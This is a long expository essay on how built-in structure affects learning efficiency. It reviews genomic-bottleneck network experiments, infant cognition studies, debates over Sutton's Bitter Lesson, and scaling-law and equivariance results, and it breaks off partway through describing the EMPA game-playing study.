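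Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea with pairs of networks. In each pair, a large network performed a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller "genome" network generated its connections. For the digit task, each neuron in the large network had a ten-bit label. The genome network took the labels of two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair of neurons produced the entire large network.

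The researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the genome network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They rebuilt the large network from this imperfect copy and repeated the cycle many times. Finally, they measured how well a newly built network performed before any training of its own.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score after full training, uncompressed |
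|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing scores 10% on both tasks. A network with 3.3 million parameters still played the video game BeamRider almost at its trained level after being compressed by a factor of about 3,500.

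These results complicate Patel's argument about storage. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 2,000 times as much space as the genome, and the BeamRider network could be compressed by a larger factor than that. So the size difference alone doesn't prove that a genome could not produce a capable network. However, a network that plays one game has few separate facts to store, while a language model stores a great many names, dates and word meanings that no short rule can generate.

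The compressed networks had a head start but did not learn any faster. On the photographs, they improved along the same curve as a randomly initialised network, starting from a later point, so they saved only the examples that network needed to reach their starting level.

Some of the inherited structure carried over to new tasks. On pictures of house numbers, a network with random starting weights needed about 20 passes through the data. A network that inherited all its weights from a photograph task needed one, and a network built from the compressed genome did just as well with 92 times fewer inherited parameters. But transferring from digits to pictures of clothing worked slightly worse than starting from scratch.

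The clearest support for Zador's idea came from a simulated cheetah learning to run. With uncompressed networks, the cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back, while with networks built from a compressed genome it ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted much faster when gravity increased by half. The compression was only 4.9-fold, so even a mild bottleneck can favour solutions that generalise.

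*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to memory. In one task, a network had to report whether the latest digits in a binary sequence had an odd or even sum, for every length up to 40 digits. The network was a chain of identical modules, and the genome network generated only the connections between them. With 80 neurons in each module, direct training has to set about 243,000 of these connections. The genome network was far smaller, and it hardly grew as the task got harder.

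Networks built this way also withstood random changes to their connections better when the modules were small. But Hamidi and colleagues define learning efficiency as task difficulty divided by the number of trained parameters, so their result is about describing a network compactly rather than learning from fewer examples.

These simulated genomes differ from real ones in two ways. First, real development involves chance. A later variant, described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), imitates this by having the genome give a range of likely strengths for each connection. Second, Shuvaev and colleagues let what a network had learned shape the next genome, as if children could inherit their parents' knowledge. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic.

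*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* avoids the second problem. Its simulated networks trained briefly, and those that scored best afterward left offspring. Each offspring inherited its parent's weights from before training, with small random changes. On a task of matching plants and animals to their attributes, 4,000 generations reduced the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The evolved networks still performed poorly on the task without training.

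Shuvaev and colleagues found the reverse, probably because the two experiments rewarded different things. One selected for performance before learning and produced a head start. The other selected for performance after learning and produced faster learning, but it had no bottleneck because offspring inherited every weight. A reviewer noted that it would be more realistic to evolve the networks on many tasks and then test them on a particular one.

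Real evolution presumably rewards both. Grimmer models childhood as a series of steps at which any failure may be fatal. The chance of surviving childhood is the product of the chances of surviving each step, so its logarithm is a sum:

log F = L(θ₀) + L(θ₁) + … + L(θ_N)

F is the chance of surviving all the steps, and L(θₙ) is the logarithm of the chance of surviving step n given the state of the brain at that step. A better brain at birth raises the early terms, and faster learning raises the later ones. In this model, evolution is a kind of meta-learning, which trains a learner over many lifetimes to learn new problems quickly.

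### What infants seem to know

None of these simulations shows what human babies inherit. Supporters of core knowledge rely mainly on how long babies look at things, since babies tend to look longer at what they find new or surprising.

In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers placed a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped where the box should have blocked it. In the other, it swung all the way down, apparently through the box. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with the full swing. The researchers concluded that infants expect a hidden object to go on existing and to be solid.

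Empiricists, who think babies acquire such expectations from experience, have two replies. One is that the infants may simply like movement. In 1999, Susan Rivera and colleagues repeated the test without first showing infants the full swing until they lost interest, and the infants looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box. The other is that a five-month-old has already been awake for perhaps 1,500 hours, so even if she expects objects to be solid, she may have learned this from experience.

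Tests on newborns avoid the second reply. Véronique Izard and colleagues played sequences of 4 or 12 syllables to babies about two days old, then showed them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The babies looked longer at the picture that matched the number they had heard. They showed the same preference with 6 and 18 but not with 4 and 8, so if they were responding to number, their sense of it was very rough.

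The evidence that people are born with knowledge about agents is mixed. Newborns prefer dots that move like a walking animal to dots that move at random, which suggests an early bias towards living things. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants of six and ten months preferred a figure that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. A later replication by dozens of laboratories, with more than 500 infants, found no such preference.

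Newborns' preference for face-like patterns is better established, but it may not be specific to faces, because newborns also prefer some other patterns with more elements in the upper half. Experiments on monkeys have had conflicting results. Zador cites an experiment in which monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred them at first sight, but a 2017 study by Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found no such preference. The monkeys in that study also lacked the usual face-selective areas in the brain.

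The newborn results are therefore good evidence for a few simple biases in what babies attend to. The case for innate beliefs about objects, or about who is helpful, is weaker.

### Whether evolution mainly supplied goals

Babies prefer to look at faces, and Marblestone thinks evolution used many such preferences to guide learning. He suspects that AI researchers have paid too little attention to loss and reward functions, the rules that determine what counts as an error or a success. He also thinks evolution may have arranged the brain's many objectives into a curriculum for its different parts.

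He relies on Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate reactions and its own simple senses.

Marblestone uses the example of a spider to explain how innate structure and learning could work together. An innate circuit detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and triggers a flinch and a negative reward. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex was representing just before it. The cortex has a general concept of spiders, so eventually hearing "there's a spider on your back" is enough to trigger the reaction. The genome specifies only a crude detector and a way to train the predictor, and learning extends the fear to situations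 for which no innate response evolved.

This would fit easily into a small genome. Patel compares a reward function to a single line of code, and a thousand such lines would take very little space. Marblestone also cites maps of cell types in the mouse brain, which show many more specialised types in the steering regions than in the cortex. He reasons that innate circuits need distinct cell types because cells have to recognise which others to connect to. The maps are good evidence that the genome specifies the steering regions in more detail than the cortex. But these regions also control functions such as body temperature and hunger, so the maps don't show how many of the cells guide learning, or how much data they save.

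Byrnes thinks people can do many things language models can't, such as founding and running a company, "but not because of their reward functions". He attributes the difference mainly to the brain's learning algorithm. He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough for an AI far more capable than any person.

His example of AlphaZero, a program that became excellent at board games by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning, shows why the two questions are separate. Rewarding it for losing instead would make it excellent at losing. The reward determines what the program becomes good at, but changing the reward in this way doesn't show how much practice the program needs.

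Rewards can still affect sample efficiency when success is rare. A player rewarded only for finishing a long maze may wander for hours without learning anything, while one also rewarded for entering new rooms learns something from each room. Marblestone could be right that innate rewards save people a lot of data even if Byrnes is right that a capable learner doesn't need elaborate ones. To measure how much data the rewards save, researchers would have to keep the learning algorithm fixed and vary only the rewards.

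### A strong bias in a small space

Marblestone and Byrnes agree that evolution did not fill the cortex with pretrained knowledge, and the size of the genome supports this view. But a small amount of inherited information can still greatly affect learning. A description of *n* bits can single out one possibility from 2ⁿ, so 100 bits can pick one learning procedure from about 10³⁰. A tendency to assume that objects persist, or to watch whatever looks like a face, would also take little information to specify and would steer a learner away from a vast number of useless conclusions.

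Knowledge of particulars takes much more space, because each word or street needs its own entry. Zador uses young rats to show how innate structure and learned knowledge combine. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, certain brain cells immediately begin to mark particular places, so the ability to form a map is innate. But the rat has to learn the map itself, and it makes a new one in each new environment. Built-in structure in people probably works in much the same way, with a small genome carrying a strong inductive bias but little knowledge, and the person learning the rest from experience.

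## The historical argument for general methods over built-in knowledge

If evolution made people better learners by building in a little structure, engineers might expect the same approach to help machines. AI researchers have been trying it since the 1950s. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that it has repeatedly produced poor results, and the essay has become the standard argument for scaling. Sutton now doubts that language models, the most heavily scaled systems, are a good example of the essay's lesson.

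### The argument and its cases

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so within slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have vastly more of it.
2. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and in the short term this always helps.
3. In the long run this approach levels off and even holds back further progress.
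4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.
5. Researchers should therefore build in only general methods of discovery, and leave out what people have already discovered.

Search here means trying many possible sequences of actions and comparing where they lead. A chess program searches by working through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and its own replies to those.

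It isn't obvious why knowledge that helps today should do harm later, as the third premise claims. Sutton's reasons are mostly practical. Researchers who spend their time encoding knowledge are not working on methods that use computation, and they grow attached to their approach. Hand-built knowledge also complicates a program, which makes it harder for the program to benefit from more computation. Finally, space, objects and other minds are too complex for anyone to describe completely.

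Sutton's first case is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply on special hardware. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton reports that they lost to hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. In vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, while modern networks learn what to look for.

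Deep Blue and Harpy both mixed human knowledge with computation, which complicates this history a little. Deep Blue's engineers hand-wrote a function for scoring positions, with advice from grandmasters. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, the most successful program in the speech competition, searched a network that its builders had compiled from rules of grammar and pronunciation. Later systems did without most of that knowledge, so the long-run trend still fits Sutton's account.

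### The structure inside AlphaZero

Critics have mostly focused on the fourth premise, because the winning systems also had built-in structure. DeepMind's Go programs are the most disputed example. The original AlphaGo of 2016 learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa" (from a blank slate).

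Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, rejects that description. He treats a mind's abilities as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representations, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and the layout of the board. Its convolutions let it recognise a pattern of stones anywhere on the board, and a special procedure exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. It also had Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out promising lines of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and spends more effort on the moves that have scored well.

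Marcus compares this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had much less built in. The table adds MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, after Marcus made this comparison.

| System | Rules of the game | Tree search | Convolutions | Procedure for symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari player (2015) | Not given | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Given | Yes | Yes | Yes |
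| AlphaZero (2017) | Given | Yes | Yes | No |
| MuZero (2019) | Learned for use in search | Yes | Yes | No |

He infers that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure, since the Atari program presumably could not have mastered Go. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and did not report the failure, but he has no evidence for that.

Marcus is right that the program started with built-in structure. This counts less against Sutton, who recommends search by name and grants that modern vision networks keep convolution "and certain kinds of invariances". Search and convolution are both much more general than a list of good chess openings. The rules of the game are a more serious exception, because they let a program simulate any number of games perfectly, and no one can give a robot equivalent rules for a kitchen.

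MuZero partly answers this objection. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched using those predictions, rather than simulating the game from supplied rules. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and did very well on Atari. Marcus had wrongly expected DeepMind to need broader built-in machinery to cover both kinds of game. But MuZero kept the tree search, and Patel notes in his 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that DeepMind had to train it separately for each game.

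Another of Marcus's points has held up better. He argued that a small set of machinery that is enough for Go may not be enough for other problems, since Go has two players, no chance and no hidden information. He proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, places and causes. In a 2017 debate with Marcus, LeCun said that none of them had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun himself, in his 1989 work on convolution, started from the premise that networks need some prior knowledge of their task to generalise well.

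### Whether human design disappeared or moved

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which accuses Sutton of "sleight of hand". Engineers no longer write rules for recognising a cat, but they design the network, choose how to train it and assemble millions of labelled pictures. Brooks regards the labels as built-in knowledge in another form.

Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour in changing light. Brooks thinks that engineers who collect enough pictures to teach a network this are building in as much knowledge as engineers who program the knowledge in directly.

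But a team that writes rules for cats has to start again for dogs, while one network design can learn both, along with thousands of other categories. In a blog post, Peike Li describes human knowledge as moving "upstream" while machines take over the layers below. Researchers first stopped designing visual features by hand, and they now design less of the training objective by hand too. Li's description seems a fair reading of the history and is compatible with most of what Brooks and Sutton each say.

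Sutton accepts ingenuity in the learning method itself. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that researchers need "fancy algorithms", as long as these improve with computation. He calls his own design "rather meaty". In his summary in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every connection has its own learned rate of change, and the system follows five steps to form a new concept, practise a skill based on it and use the skill in planning. None of this machinery is specific to a domain such as chess or image recognition, so the Bitter Lesson allows it. A system can evidently obey the Bitter Lesson and still have a lot of built-in structure.

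### Cheap computation and scarce data

Brooks also disputes the first premise. In 2019 he reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty, and that the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. This was too pessimistic as a forecast of how much computation AI would get, because companies have since bought far more chips, including chips designed for neural networks. However, some of that growth came from higher spending rather than falling prices, and Sutton's premise covers only falling prices.

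More computation may not help much if data are scarce. Suppose a learner has to predict the rolls of two dice, either of which may be loaded. If it treats the 36 possible results separately, it has to estimate 35 probabilities, since all 36 must add up to one. If it is built to assume that the dice don't affect each other, it has to estimate only ten, five for each die. After a million rolls, both methods give nearly the same answer, and the first doesn't need the built-in assumption. But after 50 rolls of fair dice, about nine of the 36 results will not have come up yet, and a faster computer would not make up for the first method's lack of data on them.

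Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued in a 2019 reply to Sutton that a learner needs little human knowledge if it has enough data, but has to rely on that knowledge when it has too little.

Sutton's cases don't test whether general methods can match human learning efficiency, because none of the winning methods was short of data. In chess and Go, a program can generate data by playing itself as often as its hardware allows. In speech and vision, the winning methods learned from large collections of recordings and photographs that people had gathered. Sutton wants machines to gather their own data by acting in the world. That would help with many skills, but a robot learning to crack eggs has to crack them in real time, which limits how much data it can collect.

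### How the cases were chosen

Sutton picked his four cases already knowing how they had turned out. A proper test would also count the general methods that got more computation and made little progress. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks what range of problems the lesson holds for. In all four cases, researchers could measure success easily and had either a simulator or plentiful recordings.

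The phrase "in the long run" also makes the claim hard to refute. Around 1970, hand-written rules displaced the perceptron, a general method. A supporter of Sutton can correctly answer that the computers of the time were too slow, but could give the same answer whenever a general method loses. Sutton is more modest about the essay than many of its admirers. He told Patel that it is an observation about one period of 70 years and need not apply to the next 70.

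### Whether language models are an instance of the lesson

Language models are a better test, because most of their progress came after the essay appeared in March 2019. They appear to confirm the lesson. Symbolic systems, with their grammars and dictionaries, had dominated work on language, but general networks trained to predict the next token overtook them as developers made the networks bigger. Sutton told Patel that he found this surprising and gratifying.

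In the same interview, from September 2025, he doubted that language models are an example of the lesson. He said they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another case of built-in human knowledge losing to a more general method. By 2026 he was calling them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They gained enormously from scale, but the finite supply of human text may hold them back.

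Rogers (2026) develops the same doubt in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. She distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. She thinks that few language researchers hold the hard reading and that language models may not fit even the soft one. Sutton was writing about knowledge that researchers put into their programs, so his argument doesn't cover knowledge that other people put into the training data.

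Rogers thinks the comparison with games misled people. A Go program can generate data for free, choose what to practise, and rely on every game being of the same quality, whereas people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She accepts that synthetic text can teach a model a format, such as a summary or a question with its answer, but argues that new facts and phrasings have to keep coming from people. She also says that developers choose training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which she compares to the old practice of writing rules from examples.

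Much of this is right, but if human-made data disqualify language models, they also disqualify half of Sutton's own cases. Speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and vision networks learned from pictures that people had labelled, yet in 2019 Sutton counted both as victories for general methods. By that standard, language models are a victory too, since no researcher had to work out the contents of the text before a model could learn from it. AI companies now pay specialists to write examples for one skill at a time, which is much closer to the hand-building Sutton warned about. Rogers cites Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did.

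Patel defends language models on practical grounds. In a reply published after the interview, he calls learning by imitation continuous with reinforcement learning and complementary to it. Human text gives a model a starting point from which some of its attempts succeed, and it can learn from those successes. StationLM quotes his comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Trask adds in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that a machine that had to rediscover everything people already know would need an enormous amount of computation. The bitter lesson's emphasis on using computation well can therefore count in favour of human data.

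Sutton told Patel that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice they became locked into relying on that knowledge and lost. He admits that his psychological explanation for this is speculation. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which started without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo. But AlphaGo had started from human games and still beaten the best human players, so imitating people did not prevent it from surpassing them.

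The sharpest disagreement is now over synthetic data. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on them is "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His colleague Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, experts would have to solve much of the problem before they could write the training examples. An interviewer objected that several newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers keep correcting the simulators. His objection is weaker in mathematics and programming, because a program can check an answer without an expert reading it.

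### Where the leading researchers stand

In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build systems that keep learning after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on something new loses what it learned before, as often happens. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by letting a few connections change quickly while most barely change, and by continually adding new units with random connections so that the network doesn't run out of variety. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he admitted reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet, which is why he has no large-scale example of his design to show. He also said "we just have to see" whether something replaces language models.

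Before he left Meta in 2025, LeCun said scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars to build world models, which are systems that predict the effects of actions. Sutskever, quoted in Transformer, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says it is now time for research again "just with big computers". Marcus still wants systems that combine neural networks with symbols.

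Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and reports that most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep improving models in the near future. Hassabis is undecided about whether scaling will be enough. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy defends language models without claiming that they learn as animals do. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*, he compares them to ghosts distilled from human writing and considers improving them a legitimate path.

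Of these researchers, only Marcus calls for a return to built-in symbols. Sutton and LeCun agree with the developers of language models that machines should learn almost everything, but disagree with them about what machines should learn from and how.

### Why the lesson is not about sample efficiency

Sutton compares methods by how good they become when computation is plentiful, not by how little data they need, so a method can do better by his measure and still need more data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Someone who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000. AlphaGo Zero used 67 times as many games and became a much better player, so the ratio doesn't compare learners at equal skill, but the victory doesn't show that the program learned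 from less data.

Sutton's history is an encouraging sign that a learner with little built-in structure can reach human skill with more data. It isn't evidence that more compute will let machines learn from as little data as a child does. Brooks could therefore be right that people need only a handful of examples where machines need millions, and this wouldn't count against Sutton's history.

Sutton calls current learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need new ideas, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that when networks do, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. When Patel pointed to models that had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad mathematics, Sutton replied that nobody knows what those models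 had already been trained on. He proposes meta-learning, in which a system would learn most of its inductive bias and engineers would build in only the means of learning it.

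## How much data built-in structure saves

Sutton wants machines to learn most of their inductive bias, but every learner must start with some. The reason is easiest to see in a case small enough that we can count every possibility.

Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether they have a red cap, spots and a ring on the stem. That makes eight kinds, and since each kind could be poisonous or safe, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After a learner has found out whether five of the kinds are poisonous, eight rules still fit. For each remaining kind, four of those rules classify it as poisonous and four as safe, so a learner with no preference among the rules can only guess.

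If the learner assumes that a single feature determines whether a mushroom is poisonous, it starts with only six possible rules. Three well-chosen mushrooms are then enough to find the right rule and classify all eight kinds. But if the poison depends on two features together, the assumption excludes the correct rule, and the learner will never find it, however many mushrooms it sees.

### Lower curves and steeper curves

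Scaling laws make it possible to calculate what a piece of structure is worth. Over a wide range, the error above its floor is roughly

error = c / n^β

where n is the number of examples, c is a constant, and the exponent β sets how steeply the error falls. Structure can help by lowering c or by raising β.

If structure halves c, the learner reaches the same error with m examples instead of n, where (c/2)/m^β = c/n^β, so m = n / 2^(1/β). With β at 0.28, about the value DeepMind fitted for language models in its Chinchilla work, 2^(1/0.28) is about 12. The learner therefore needs about a twelfth as many examples, whether it would otherwise have needed a thousand or a trillion. Reducing the number of examples by a factor of 100,000, roughly the gap between people and language models, would require making c about 25 times smaller.

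A higher exponent β saves a larger share of the data when the learner would otherwise need more examples. If β doubles from 0.28 to 0.56 and c stays the same, the learner needs only the square root of the original number of examples.

| Examples needed without the structure | With c halved | With β doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 84,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 84 billion | 1 million |

Whether scale can make structure irrelevant depends largely on how the structure changes the learning curve. If it only halves c, a developer with twelve times as much data can do without it. If it improves the exponent, no fixed multiple of data is enough, because the saving keeps growing. The two curves can also meet if a flexible learner eventually works out the same structure from its data, or if the built-in structure is slightly wrong and leaves its learner with a higher floor. Sutton's history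 consists of cases where the curves crossed.

### What mathematicians have proved

Engineers have long credited the shared detectors of convolutional networks with saving data. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that the saving can be very large. They compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network by setting some connections to zero and making others equal. Since both networks can represent the answer, any difference in how much data they need must come from which solution training finds.

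In one task, each example is a list of d random numbers, and the answer is "yes" if the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a fixed number of examples, however long the list is. A theorem shows that a fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to d². For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and d² is about 9.4 million, though the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the exact number of examples needed.

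The proof uses the fact that a fully connected network has no built-in assumptions about how its inputs are arranged. Suppose we apply the same rotation in d-dimensional space to every training and test example, so that each new number is a mixture of all the old ones. A fully connected network with random starting weights does exactly as well on the mixtures as on the originals. It has no bias towards the original task over any rotated version, so it can identify the right one only from the examples. A rotation in d dimensions has about d²/2 adjustable numbers, which is why the network needs so many examples. The wiring of a convolutional network excludes most of these mixtures from the start.

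Adam, a widely used training method, does not treat all rotations alike. Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap for methods of this kind, proportional to d, on a different task. They also ran experiments on real photographs, where the label depended on which of two colour channels was stronger. Convolutional networks with ten channels per layer consistently beat fully connected networks with thousands of units. But these tasks suit convolution unusually well, and nobody has proved a gap of this size for tasks such as recognising cats.

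Other theorems concern symmetries, which are changes to the input that leave the answer the same or alter it predictably. Rotating a molecule, for example, doesn't change its energy. In 2023 Behrooz Tahmasebi and Stefanie Jegelka calculated how much data symmetry saves in kernel regression, a simpler relative of neural networks. Building in the four quarter turns of a square, a finite symmetry, is equivalent to having four times as many examples, which lowers the error by a constant factor. A continuous symmetry, such as rotation through any angle, also reduces the number of dimensions the learner has to cover. This improves the exponent, so the error falls faster as examples are added.

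### Images: structure that stopped helping

The best-known test at scale came from image recognition, where convolutional networks dominated until about 2020. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a language model processes words. It has much less built-in structure than a convolutional network and has to learn from data how the patches relate to each other.

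*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) reports that vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size. After pretraining on larger collections, one with about 300 million images, they approached or beat the best results of the time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

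Hardware explains some of the reversal. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that newer chips favoured transformers, and that much of the later progress in vision transformers can be carried back into convolutional networks, though this takes more computation. Even at face value, the result applies when data are plentiful. Convolution still worked better when the learner was limited to 1.3 million pictures.

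### Physics: a lower curve

A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. For example, rotating a scene rotates the network's prediction, even if the network was never trained on rotated scenes. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested how much data this saves by comparing a standard transformer with one that had equivariance built in. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fell and collided. Given an object's shape and its position at two moments, each network had to predict where every corner of the object's surface would be at the next moment.

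With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard one at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Error fell with compute at similar rates, with exponents of 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the standard one, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. At these rates, the standard network would need about 13 times as much compute to match the equivariant network's error. The measurements are too uncertain to forecast whether more compute would close the gap, but if the small difference in exponents were real, the two errors would become equal at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest run.

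The practical advantage may be smaller than 13-fold. Brehmer and colleagues compared theoretical operation counts, but an equivariant network could take ten times as long to train as a non-equivariant one with the same count because it ran less efficiently on the chips.

The researchers then fixed the compute and varied the number of distinct examples. With little data, the equivariant network did far better than the standard network. But when they added data augmentation, showing the standard network the same scenes in new orientations on every pass, it became just as data-efficient after thousands of passes. Compute did replace built-in structure here, but the researchers still had to know that orientation doesn't matter, and they put that knowledge into the training data instead of the architecture.

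DeepMind made a similar change in AlphaFold 3, its 2024 program for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The previous version had a component designed to respect rotation. AlphaFold 3 replaced it with a more general network that works directly on the atoms' coordinates and learns from randomly rotated copies of its training examples. The new program was more accurate on many problems, so the component was evidently not essential, even in a field with relatively few measured examples. However, DeepMind changed much else at the same time and kept other built-in structure, such as a table of relations between every pair of building blocks. We therefore can't tell from the program's success how much data a version designed to respect rotation would have saved.

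### Molecules: a steeper curve

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a clear exception to researchers' common assumption that a better architecture lowers the curve by a constant factor without changing its slope. They trained networks of four designs to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, which normally takes compute-intensive quantum calculations. The training data included up to 34 million molecules, containing about 920 million atoms.

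| Network | Geometry built in | Data exponent β | Compute exponent | Extra data needed to cut error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None for rotation | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1,700 times |
| EGNN | Directions that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.17 | 370 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.26 | 100 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.75 | 0.40 | 22 times |

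The last column follows from the data exponents and applies when the network is large enough that only the amount of data limits its performance. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, so the more elaborate networks kept their advantage despite running less efficiently.

Augmentation did not close the gap here. When the researchers trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, rotated copies kept the plain network from overfitting, but its compute exponent stayed at about 0.14 and eSEN's lead kept growing. Penalising the plain network for wrong predictions on rotated copies also left the exponent unchanged, and each training step took six times as much compute.

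Symmetry alone probably doesn't explain the steeper slopes. The molecules have 27 atoms on average, which gives 81 coordinates, or 78 after removing the three dimensions of rotation. If the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as some theories hold, it should improve by about 4%, yet it more than doubled between the plain network and eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh accept that the number of dimensions is unlikely to be the full explanation. eSEN's compute exponent also improved further when they gave it more detailed geometric quantities. Since eSEN already respected rotation, that improvement must have come from a richer description of shape. The study is good evidence that an architecture fitted to its subject can change the slope, but weaker evidence that symmetry is the reason.

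It also covers only one subject, and every network in it was small enough to train on a single chip. For language, nobody has found a comparably exact symmetry to build in.

### An agent with objects, physics and goals built in

Convolution and equivariance are quite general. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program with much more built in. EMPA plays simple Atari-style video games. Its built-in assumptions are that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that these objects may move, chase or flee, and that they affect each other only when they touch. It also has a built-in list of 14 possible effects, such as destroying or teleporting an object, and a built-in assumption that a game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

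EMPA learns a new game by working out which of these rules apply. It compares possible descriptions of the game with what has happened so far and keeps the most probable one. To gather evidence, it brings together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. It then uses its current description to simulate the results of different moves, and counts reaching subgoals, such as fetching a key, as progress long before the game awards any points.

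Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, each with four to six levels. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, so that people couldn't recognise a key or a monster by its looks. The researchers scored efficiency as

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

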